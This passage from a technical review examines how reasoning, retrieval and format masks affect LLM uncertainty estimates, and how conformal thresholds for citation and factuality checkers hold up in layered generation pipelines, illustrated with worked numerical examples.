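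Requesting more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time when the researchers requested 90 percent confidence, and 64 percent of the time when they requested 99. Ranges built from its token probabilities when it answered with a single number contained the answer 85 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. The model's token probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote.

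Epstein and colleagues also argue that reasoning first narrows a model's uncertainty. They define the narrowing as

$$\text{TI} = H(Y \mid X) - \mathbb{E}_R\left[H(Y \mid X, R)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy, $X$ the question, $Y$ the answer and $R$ the reasoning the model has written. Suppose half of the possible lines of reasoning make the model 95 percent sure of 3.6 million, and the other half make it 95 percent sure of 4.2 million. Across all of them, each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. After any single one, the entropy is only 0.20, so the narrowing is 0.49. Sampling several lines of reasoning would reveal the disagreement.

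This part of the paper is theoretical, and the FermiEval results don't test it. Good reasoning should make a model more certain, so a fall in entropy isn't a fault in itself. It becomes a problem if bad reasoning raises confidence just as much.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found this pattern in models that answer questions about images. They measured how well each signal ranks answers by the prediction rejection ratio. It is 1 if rejecting the least confident answers first removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems:

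| Measure | No reasoning | Reasoning on request | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Yes-or-no question about its own answer | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Reasoning made the answers more accurate but their token probabilities less informative. The model has usually reached its answer during the reasoning, so the final answer is highly probable whether or not it is right. To test this explanation on another set of questions, Welch and colleagues hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning. The ratio for token probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

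Agreement improved or held steady on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, where the task is to identify a pet's breed, agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264, and reasoning didn't improve accuracy either.

Text models show a similar effect. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort raised the expected calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since all the answers were wrong, the increase came entirely from the models' greater confidence in them.

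Letting the model reason freely before a constrained answer protects accuracy, but it probably makes the answer's token probability a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, even if the program reads that probability before masking disallowed tokens. Agreement across several complete runs, each with its own reasoning, is likely to be more reliable.

### Retrieved text in the prompt

A retrieved passage can make a model more certain without making it more accurate. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, gave two 7-billion-parameter models factual questions with and without documents. For Llama 2, average semantic entropy on one set was 4.86 with no document, 4.37 with an irrelevant one and 3.19 with the right one. (They used a different formula, so these values aren't comparable with the 0.90 above.)

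The drop in semantic entropy with an irrelevant document is less alarming than it looks. Entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32 where the answer stayed the same, so the overall drop must come from questions where the answer changed. Some of the new answers may have been refusals, which would lower entropy because samples easily agree on them. In *I Don't Know* (2026), systems given irrelevant passages and allowed to answer "I don't know" gave that answer in 114 of 120 runs with a GPT model and in all 120 with Mistral. However, even with relevant passages, an added self-check cut one system's confident answers from 22 to 12 out of 30.

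Retrieval causes a more serious problem when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Uncertainty should then rise, but with a standard keyword search, average semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55. In the revenue example, a model that answered 3.6 million without documents might answer 4.2 million with more confidence when given a passage about 2024. Entropy was still somewhat useful, since it averaged lower, between 3.0 and 3.2, for right answers given with retrieval. But a pipeline that judged the wrong answers by scores typical of answers without documents would probably accept many of them.

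Soudani and colleagues improved the uncertainty signal by adding a source-based checker. They multiplied the uncertainty by a factor between 0.2 and 1.2. The factor is highest when the old and new answers differ and the document supports neither, and lowest when the answers agree and the document fully supports them. With the best checker, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.67 to 0.76, from 0.73 to 0.80 and from 0.64 to 0.72 on the three question sets. The correction depends on the checker's accuracy. If the checker accepted 4.2 because the number appears in the report, the correction would make the wrong answer look more certain.

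Stated confidence has similar problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on retrieved Wikipedia passages and found an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.4 for each. In a controlled test of two of the models, adding two passages that contradicted the correct one made the models wrong more often, but their stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages raised their confidence.

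The researchers then trained models to judge the passages before answering, which improved calibration. One of their rules is that a model should answer from memory when passages conflict. That may suit trivia questions, but it would be a bad rule for questions about a company that has published a correction to its accounts.

### Agreement among constrained answers

Agreement between samples means less when a constraint leaves few possible answers. If a mask permits only two labels and the model picks between them at random, the more common label will still get 62 percent of ten samples on average, and at least seven of the ten about a third of the time. An agreement score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence with two options, though it would be much stronger if the model could have written any number. Masking can also cause overconfidence, which then affects the masked samples.

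The closest available test concerns function calls, where the required format and the list of functions already narrow the output. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) drew ten samples per request from eight open models. Each set of ten had 3.4 different meanings on average, compared with 6.4 for ordinary questions. In one case, a model added an unwanted "year=1882" to a call, and every sample repeated it.

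Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 on the combined tasks, so agreement among samples was still informative, but the token probability of a single answer did better, at 0.76. Ignoring the order of a function's arguments when grouping the calls raised semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.74. On requests that the available functions could fulfil, raising the temperature or drawing 30 samples made semantic entropy perform roughly as well as token probability.

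The researchers also improved the calibration of token probability by counting only the tokens that carry a decision, such as the choice of function or a parameter's value. This reduced calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091. For the revenue record, this would mean scoring the digits of 4.2 and ignoring the braces and field names.

Ye and colleagues didn't use a format mask, but only 3.4 percent of the outputs failed to parse, so a mask would probably have changed little. Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would sample answers to the same questions with and without a mask and compare how well agreement predicts errors.

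In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), models gave little probability to the answer "Uncertain", but removing that option pushed middling scores for "Yes" towards the extremes. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) suggests that models abstain more readily in free text than when choosing from labelled answers. A pipeline could therefore measure agreement among free-text drafts and only then apply the schema.

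Repairing the mask's bias can also make agreement a weaker check. Sequential Monte Carlo, one of the repair methods described earlier, copies promising candidates during generation, so several final answers may share the same beginning. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) tested this kind of sampling on reasoning problems. Entropy over the candidates' weighted answers had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.78 to 0.81 for the probability of a single sequence. Candidates that share a beginning tend to repeat its mistakes, so a pipeline that needs an agreement score should draw independent samples.

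For database queries, a program can compare results instead of wording, so two queries that look different count as agreeing if they return the same rows. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effective but warns that running many queries may use too many resources on a large company database.

### Training a model to omit doubtful claims

Uncertainty can also act before the text is finished. In factuality-controlled generation, the user requests a level such as 90 percent, and the model tries to write an answer in which at least that share of the facts is correct. This is a soft constraint. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to do this for biographies. They made the training examples as follows:

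1. The model writes a biography, and GPT-4 splits it into separate facts.
2. The model gives each fact a P(True) score.
3. The program removes the lowest-scoring facts one at a time until the share that Wikipedia supports reaches the requested level.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a new biography.

The amount of detail lost depends on how well the confidence scores rank the facts. Suppose a biography has ten facts, ranked from least to most confident, and the first, second and fifth are wrong. Removing the first two leaves seven correct out of eight, enough to meet a target of 80 percent correct. Reaching 90 percent requires removing the first five, two of which are correct.

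The table shows how often biographies of 183 new people met the requested level.

| Method | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request in the prompt only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Request after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped most at the strictest level, but more than three quarters of the biographies still contained an error when the user asked for no errors. At the 80 percent level, about five more people's biographies met the target than with no request. On these figures, a user who wants 80 percent would do better to request 100 percent, because a fully correct biography also meets every lower level, though it would contain fewer facts.

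Gong and colleagues plot the loss of detail as a curve. Stricter requests produced biographies with fewer facts, but at a given accuracy the trained model generally kept more facts than the untrained one. They tested only one model and one kind of text. The method also has the same weakness as P(True), because false claims that the model is confident about will be among the last it learns to leave out.

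## Setting the threshold at which a checker flags a claim

Most checkers output a score, such as semantic entropy, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the pipeline flags a claim. Suppose a checker rates support from 0 to 1 and gives 0.35 to the claim that revenue in 2023 was 4.2 million euros. A pipeline that flags scores up to 0.4 stops the claim, but one that flags scores only up to 0.3 lets it through.

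### Five checkers on the same citations

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a checker's strictness affects the share of citations judged unsupported in scientific answers, in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. Four open models of 27 to 35 billion parameters answered questions that draw on several research papers. Each model ran in two published literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and in a plain version without either. Five checkers then judged whether each cited passage supported its sentence. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3 to about 18 percent, and on the same outputs the strictest checker's figure was three to six times the most lenient one's.

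The researchers also ran the checkers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with passages. People had labelled 137 of the 208 pairs as supported and 71 as unsupported. The published figures are recall and specificity, which translate into these rates:

| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 92% | 50% |
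| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 97% | 75% |

The AttrScore prompt came from tests on these same pairs. On 802 other pairs, AttrScore caught 48 percent of the unsupported claims, with 6 percent false alarms.

Goo and colleagues attribute much of the spread between 3 and 18 percent to false alarms by the strict checkers. That is plausible, but the SciFact rates can't apply directly to the generated answers. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly flagged 75 percent of supported claims on SciFact but flagged only about 18 percent of all the generated citations, so its false-alarm rate must have been much lower on those citations. Nobody labelled the generated citations by hand, so the true share of unsupported ones is unknown.

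### Agreement on what to flag

Three of the checkers assessed the same 300 generated citations and mostly agreed on which were supported, but not on which to flag. The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

| Checkers | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on supported | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
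| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags. For AttrScore and GPT-4o, this is 10/33, or 0.30.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in strictness. AttrScore raised 13 flags and DeBERTa-NLI raised 53, so their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa-NLI had flagged everything AttrScore did. But AttrScore and GPT-4o raised similar numbers of flags and could have reached 0.79, so their disagreement comes from flagging different citations. The estimates are rough because there are so few flags, and the 95 percent interval for that pair runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

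Goo and colleagues point out that a majority vote would not reveal the true error rate either, because the checkers could make the same mistakes, so they use human labels. When they set these three checkers' thresholds to give equal catch rates on SciFact, the false-alarm rates were similar. The AUROC values were between 0.87 and 0.90. They therefore chose AttrScore, which is cheap and runs on one graphics card, and focused on where to set its threshold.

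Tuning the threshold works only if a checker gives finely graded scores. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, found that most tools' confidence scores cluster at a few values. For seven of eight tools, changing the threshold from the default of 0.5 to the best value raised the F1 score by less than 0.35 percentage points. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 8 points, but its false-alarm rate rose to 34 percent.

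### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Goo and colleagues apply it to the catch rate:

1. They collect $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported.
2. They run the checker on these and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They choose the share $\alpha$ of unsupported citations that they are willing to miss.
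4. They take the score at position $k$ as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

5. They flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine unsupported citations have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.58. For a target of catching 80 percent, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.41. The checker flags the 4.2 claim because its score, 0.35, is below that threshold.

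A tenth unsupported citation can score below all nine, above all nine, or in one of the eight gaps between them. If it comes from the same source as the others, all ten positions are equally likely. In eight of them its score is at most 0.41, so the pipeline has the guaranteed 80 percent chance of catching it. For 90 percent, the threshold would have to be 0.58. For 95 percent, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the pipeline would have to flag everything. A 95 percent guarantee needs at least 19 examples.

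The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the ten citations would leave no clue as to which one was new. The guarantee holds even for a useless checker, but that checker would have to flag most of the supported citations as well.

Adding 1 to $n$ matters when there are few labeled examples. With 25 examples and a target of 90 percent, the formula gives position 24 and an expected catch rate of 24/26, or 92.3 percent. Goo and colleagues measured a rate of 92.2 percent over repeated random splits of their data. Taking the 90th percentile of the 25 scores instead caught 84.8 percent. With about 200 examples, the difference almost disappeared.

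The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, but a pipeline has only one set. With 25 examples, there is a 27 percent chance that the resulting threshold catches less than 90 percent of future errors. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that also limits this risk. For unsupported citations alone, the same binomial calculation shows that 29 examples are enough to be 95 percent sure of catching at least 90 percent, if the threshold is the highest of the 29 scores. The stricter rule also produces more false alarms.

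### Harder errors and larger review budgets

Goo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. Each of their 1,375 unsupported examples paired an answer with a passage from the same paper that did not support it. On held-out examples of this kind, the catch rate matched the target at 90, 94 and 98 percent.

Those examples were easy, with an average support score of 0.20. The 71 unsupported pairs from SciFact averaged 0.50, because their passages discuss the claim directly but contradict it. The same thresholds caught far fewer of them.

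| Threshold | Easy examples caught | Harder examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

At its default setting, AttrScore caught 54 percent of these 71 pairs, so the threshold with the 90 percent guarantee did worse on them than no calibration. Goo and colleagues consider the SciFact pairs close to the hardest case, so the catch rate in practice probably lies between 37 and 90 percent. A misattribution like the 4.2 record would probably be among the harder errors to catch.

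The guarantee looked cheap on the easy examples. At a threshold of 0.42, a person would have had to review these shares of the generated citations:

| System | Gemma-4-26B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenScholar | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| PaperQA2 | 3.2% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 6.1% |

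Catching 90 percent of the harder examples required a threshold of 0.83, which flagged about 46 percent of the generated citations. In a survey with 300 cited sentences written with OpenScholar, the reviewer would have to check about 138 sentences instead of about 10. At that point, improving the checker would help more than adjusting the threshold.

Before sending a flagged citation to a person, the pipeline tries to repair it. A keyword search proposes another supplied passage, and the checker tests whether that passage supports the claim. On QASA, the search ranked the right passage first 69 percent of the time. In the generated answers, however, most of the citations that warranted a flag could not be repaired, because no other supplied passage supported the claim. The repair also gives an unsupported claim a second chance to pass the checker, and the guarantee covers only one test.

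For a new pipeline, Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations and recalculating the threshold from the unsupported ones. But a threshold calculated this way can't be higher than the old one. If the old threshold was 0.42, every flagged citation scored 0.42 or less, so the new threshold couldn't reach the 0.83 that the harder errors required. The labelled sample has to include citations that the checker passed. A random sample would work, but if 5 percent of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported examples takes about 4,000 labels.

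Changing the threshold cannot make a checker that tests whether a passage supports a claim also test whether the claim is true. Goo and colleagues also applied AttrScore to 843 questions from PubMedQA, where the label is whether a medical study's conclusion is yes or no. Agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They describe this as the intended result, since the checker judges only support. A broken checker would also score near zero, so the evidence that AttrScore can judge support comes from the SciFact results.

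### Removing claims until a bound holds

In an older use of the method, the pipeline deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, sought a guarantee for the whole answer, such as a 90 percent chance that it contains no false claim. This differs from catching 90 percent of errors. If an answer has two unsupported claims and the checker has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each, it catches both only 81 percent of the time.

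They split each calibration answer into claims, score the claims and label them by hand. They then find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim from that answer. Suppose an answer has claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. This answer needs a threshold of 0.6, because keeping only claims that score above 0.6 removes the false claim, along with the true one at 0.3. The program sorts the thresholds for all the answers and picks one with the same formula for $k$.

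In tests on GPT-4, a claim's score was how often it reappeared in five further answers to the same prompt. Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies that were free of false claims from about a quarter to about 80 percent, and kept around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10 percent of the steps raised the share of error-free answers by some 15 percentage points. In one case, GPT-4 had to add three powers of $i$ and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step, which left a correct but unfinished calculation.

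The evidence came from 50 prompts per dataset. The method applies one threshold to every prompt and assumes that new prompts and answers resemble the old ones. Later work has tried to fix both weaknesses.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026) note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold can be too lenient for hard prompts and too strict for easy ones. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the threshold vary with the prompt so that the guarantee also holds for subgroups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) instead rescales the scores for each prompt and then applies one threshold. In reasoning, deleting a step can leave later steps without a basis, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning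 with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, try to delete fewer true claims. They score each claim with a weighted average of three models' scores, because the models tend to miss different false claims. They then multiply the claims' averaged scores together, starting with the most certain claim, and stop before the product falls below the threshold. With scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims. They also set a separate threshold for each group of questions.

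On medical questions with a 90 percent target, this method kept 50 percent of the claims, compared with 31 percent for Cherian and colleagues' method and 2 percent for Mohri and Hashimoto's. On the ExpertQA dataset, it kept only 15 percent, barely more than the 13 percent for Mohri and Hashimoto's method. An answer missing 85 percent of its claims is rarely much use, even if the rest are true.

### When the generator or the prompts change

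An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success in the usual measure of factuality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how many answers still had claims after filtering, and checked whether those claims were enough to answer the question. At high factuality targets, many answers were empty or useless.

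They also calibrated the threshold on 50 human-labelled examples from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a different model, Qwen3-4B. Factuality could fall below the target, most of all on mathematics. Some entailment models kept factuality above the target when used as scorers, but they removed many more true claims and did not keep it above the target when other models wrote the answers.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding a similar share of false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. Goo and colleagues found much the same pattern with citations a few months later. Chen and colleagues' test comes close to measuring the effect of harder errors, though Goo and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work in this area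 that does so.

Labelling new data after every change is expensive, so *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the old labels. It estimates how common each kind of prompt and response is now compared with the calibration data, and gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. In a simulated shift on medical questions, the target was for 90 percent of answers to be free of false claims. A fixed threshold achieved about 81 percent, while reweighting achieved about 90 percent and kept 72 percent of the claims. On real user prompts, the method missed its target for about the first 50 prompts and came close after about 150.

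The share of claims a method keeps is hard to compare between papers. On the same medical dataset, Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 91 percent of claims in Hu and colleagues' test and 2 percent in Noh and colleagues'. The threshold was too lenient in Hu and colleagues' test, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the method kept only 6 percent in Noh and colleagues' test even with an 80 percent target. The two teams probably scored the claims differently.

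Reweighting also has a limit that more unlabelled data can't remove. Suppose a company switches to a new model and the checker's support scores rise. The new model may be citing better, or it may be making more convincing mistakes, and the scores look the same in both cases. Han and colleagues prove more generally that if the relation between inputs and correct labels can change freely, no method without new labels can guarantee a catch rate unless it sometimes flags more than it needs to. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that this relation stays the same. That assumption seems reasonable when users move from one medical topic to another, but riskier when a different model writes the answers.

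### From unconstrained to constrained output

Adding a mask changes the generator, even though the underlying model stays the same. A threshold set on unconstrained output can then fail because the scores or the errors change.

Masking changes the scores directly if they come from the generator's own token probabilities. In the earlier example, the model gave the label "joy" a probability of 0.06 before masking and 0.75 after it. A pipeline that flags scores of 0.42 or lower would flag the label before masking and accept it afterwards.

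No study covered here tests this with masks, but in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested two other settings that alter probabilities, temperature and quantization (the precision with which the model's numbers are stored). Their program returns a set of answers to each multiple-choice question, and the set should include the right answer 90 percent of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, it met that target when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the sets included the right answer 64 percent of the time on average across eight models, and that average was 51 percent with the worst choice of calibration settings.

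For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7, and the program includes every answer above 0.25. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the right answer falls to 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16, and drops out of the set. A mask can move probabilities further. The size of the effect is hard to predict, since results for some combinations of model and dataset hardly changed in Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests.

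A separate checker that reads only the finished text avoids this problem, but the mask still changes which errors reach it. Suppose a model writes 100 unsupported citations without a constraint. In 80 of them the quotation is not in the source, and the checker catches all 80. The other 20 are misattributions with genuine quotations, and it catches 10, for an overall catch rate of 90 percent. Now suppose a copying mask makes false quotations impossible, while the checker and its threshold stay the same. If those 80 errors disappear, the catch rate falls to 50 percent, but the pipeline still misses only 10 errors. If the mask turns the 80 into misattributions instead, and the checker catches half of those too, the pipeline misses 50.

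These numbers are made up, but they are modelled on Goo and colleagues' tests, where the catch rate fell from 90 percent on easy examples to 37 percent on hard ones. Constraints on citations remove the errors that are easiest to recognise, so a catch rate measured without the constraints is probably too high.

A method that builds the threshold into generation has the same problem. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers whose claims have high factuality scores, instead of deleting claims afterwards. The answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially where claims depend on each other. But each threshold produces a different distribution of answers, so the method has to reweight its calibration data to estimate the error rate at each threshold.

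As with confidence scores, developers should recalibrate the threshold on constrained output, and again when the model or the temperature changes. If a pipeline switches between a few known settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating for each one and using the most cautious threshold for all of them. For a checker that flags low scores, that is the highest threshold, so a pipeline with thresholds of 0.42 and 0.83 would use 0.83 for both settings and send more claims to review.

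## Running constraints and checks together

In a pipeline with both safeguards, the only errors that reach the checker are those the constraint let through or created. The table combines the findings so far. "Grounding" here means only supplying documents in the prompt.

| Kind of error | Hard constraint | Grounding | Source-based checker | Uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong form | Removed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
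| Value outside the permitted range | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Non-existent source | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Unsupported claim | Made worse | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Claim supported by a source that is itself wrong | Missed | Made worse | Missed | Missed |
| Omission | Reduced | Reduced | Made worse | Made worse |

Some cells in the table depend on the pipeline's design. "Removed" applies only if the mask is sound, the output is finished and the list of sources is closed. A constraint makes unsupported claims more common when it turns malformed answers into wrong ones or requires a value that the source doesn't give. Grounding makes a bad source more harmful, because a model that would otherwise have given the correct revenue of 3.9 million may copy a misprinted 3.6 million from the source. Checkers and uncertainty estimates cause omissions if the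 pipeline deletes the claims they flag. If the pipeline sends those claims to a person instead, these tools don't cause omissions, but they still miss existing ones.

None of the four removes unsupported claims, so these tend to accumulate in a pipeline that handles everything else well. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) counted the errors in one such pipeline. A program works out the best credit cards for a customer, and a language model explains the choice and lists its claims with their evidence. Fixed rules then test whether the evidence exists, whether the names and numbers are on lists of allowed values, and whether the evidence is the right type. For example, a claim that a card justifies its fee must cite a fee calculation.

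After one round of repair, the checks found no citations of invented evidence, no disallowed names, and only one disallowed number in 150 explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.6. But 841 of its roughly 1,840 claims cited the wrong type of evidence. Many of these claims may have been true, since the rule checks only the type of evidence cited. The rules also cover only the values that the model lists, so they miss a wrong number that appears in the prose but not in the list.

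### A worked example

Suppose a model without a constraint writes 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, 100 are well formed but wrong, and 100 are malformed. A parser rejects the malformed ones. With a constraint, those 100 become 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, for a total of 860 right and 140 wrong. The checker flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, and the pipeline withholds every flagged answer.

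| Pipeline | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser only | 800 | 100 | 11.1% |
| Constraint only | 860 | 140 | 14.0% |
| Parser and checker | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Constraint and checker | 774 | 28 | 3.5% |
| Same, but checker catches only 40% of the 40 new errors | 774 | 44 | 5.4% |

With the checker in place, adding the constraint delivers 54 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does less than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the checker catches only 40 percent of the new errors, the constraint adds 24 wrong answers instead of 8, and the limit falls to about two times.

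The share of wrong answers rises because 40 percent of the recovered answers are wrong, compared with 11 percent of the answers that were well formed from the start. To keep the share at 2.7 percent, the checker would have to catch 96 percent of the new errors. The share can fall when the model gets the content right and only the layout wrong, as with the receipt prices in Chavan's tests. If the constraint turned the 100 malformed answers into 95 right and 5 wrong, the share would fall to 2.5 percent.

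A designer therefore needs to know the checker's catch rate on errors that have passed the constraint. An overall catch rate can be misleading, as in Goo and colleagues' tests, where the rate fell from 90 to 37 percent. A checker catches nothing if it only tests a property that the constraint already guarantees, such as whether each number appears in the source.

### Fewer errors, less reliable flags

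A constraint that works well also changes what a flag means. If $p$ is the share of claims that are bad, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{cp}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

A checker might catch 90 percent of bad claims and wrongly flag 10 percent of good ones. If 200 of 1,000 claims are bad, it flags 180 of them and 80 good ones, so 69 percent of its flags are right. If better constraints and grounding reduce the bad claims to 50, the same checker flags 45 of them and 95 good ones, so only 32 percent of its flags are right. Fewer bad claims get through (5 instead of 20), but a reviewer now finds nothing wrong with about two out of three flagged claims and may stop reading them carefully.

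For this checker, half of the flags are right when 10 percent of the claims are bad. Below that rate, a pipeline that deletes every flagged claim deletes more good claims than bad ones. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. If the checker caught 40 percent of 50 bad claims, only 17 percent of its flags would be right.

### Adding layers to legal decisions

Ma and colleagues, who separate generation-time layers from post-generation ones, tested their method on 60 invented disputes about which country's courts have jurisdiction. They added one layer at a time and ran each version three times per case. A decision counted as a success if it was well formed, obeyed a set of consistency rules, matched the reference answer on four points and was released.

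| Pipeline | Successful decisions | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40.6% | 1,177 |
| Adding retrieved legal provisions | 53.3% | 1,466 |
| Adding a strict schema | 56.1% | 1,746 |
| Adding an audit and one repair | 79.4% | 2,392 |

The schema contributed little because 178 of the 180 outputs were already well formed without it. The 95 percent interval for its effect runs from −3.3 to 9.4 percentage points. The audit contributed far more. In one case, two parties in Italy had agreed to use Swedish courts. The model correctly concluded that the Italian court should decline the case, but classified the jurisdiction type as "exclusive" instead of "agreement". The audit flagged the mismatch, and the model corrected the type.

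Part of the audit's gain is built in, because the audit enforces consistency rules that also count towards success. But agreement with the reference answers, which the audit did not have access to, also rose from 58.3 to 80.0 percent. Of the 62 outputs that the pipeline tried to repair, 40 went from disagreeing with the reference to agreeing with it, and 3 went the other way. The four reference points don't cover the whole answer. Experts rejected one answer that had passed every automatic test, because it inferred that the courts of Amsterdam had jurisdiction merely from the fact that the trader was based in the Netherlands.

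Ma and colleagues didn't run the audit without the schema, so their experiment can't show whether using both works better than the audit alone.

Their railway experiment shows how much the source of feedback can matter. The model filled in railway layouts under generation-time constraints, and 23 of 72 attempts passed every check. That number rose to 29 when the model reviewed its own work, and to 51 when it received the validator's error messages instead. The second method also rejected any change that broke a check the layout had already passed, so the messages may not explain the whole difference. A stronger model passed 18 of 24 tasks before repair and 22 after either kind of repair.

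### Checking evidence before the final answer

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, put the checker in the middle of the pipeline. They use grounding, a soft constraint, instead of a mask:

1. The model reads five retrieved passages and drafts an answer with citations. An entailment model removes every statement that the cited passages don't support.
2. The model takes each passage separately, decides whether it is useful and, if so, answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model again removes unsupported statements, and the software attaches the citation to the rest.
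3. The model merges the surviving statements into a final answer, with instructions not to change their meaning.

The researchers then removed one part at a time. These are the results for Llama3-8B on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions:

| Version | Expected answers found | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with citations | 38.4% | 69.5 |
| Full system | 41.6% | 77.7 |
| Without the entailment check | 41.6% | 68.9 |
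| Without the draft | 39.2% | 73.6 |
| Without the separate passages | 38.6% | 75.4 |

Without the check, the citations were no better than with an ordinary prompt, but the answers contained as many of the expected facts as they did with the check. The check therefore improved the match between claims and sources, but not the answers' correctness. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the citation score follows a benchmark that also uses entailment for automatic grading, so a similar model may have both filtered and graded the statements.

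Filtering may also remove claims that an answer needs. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations, the full system's answers contained fewer of the expected claims than the best alternative's for all five models tested. An explanation often combines several passages or adds a step that no passage states, and a strict entailment check would remove such a step. The final merge is another weak point because the model rewrites the text after the last check.

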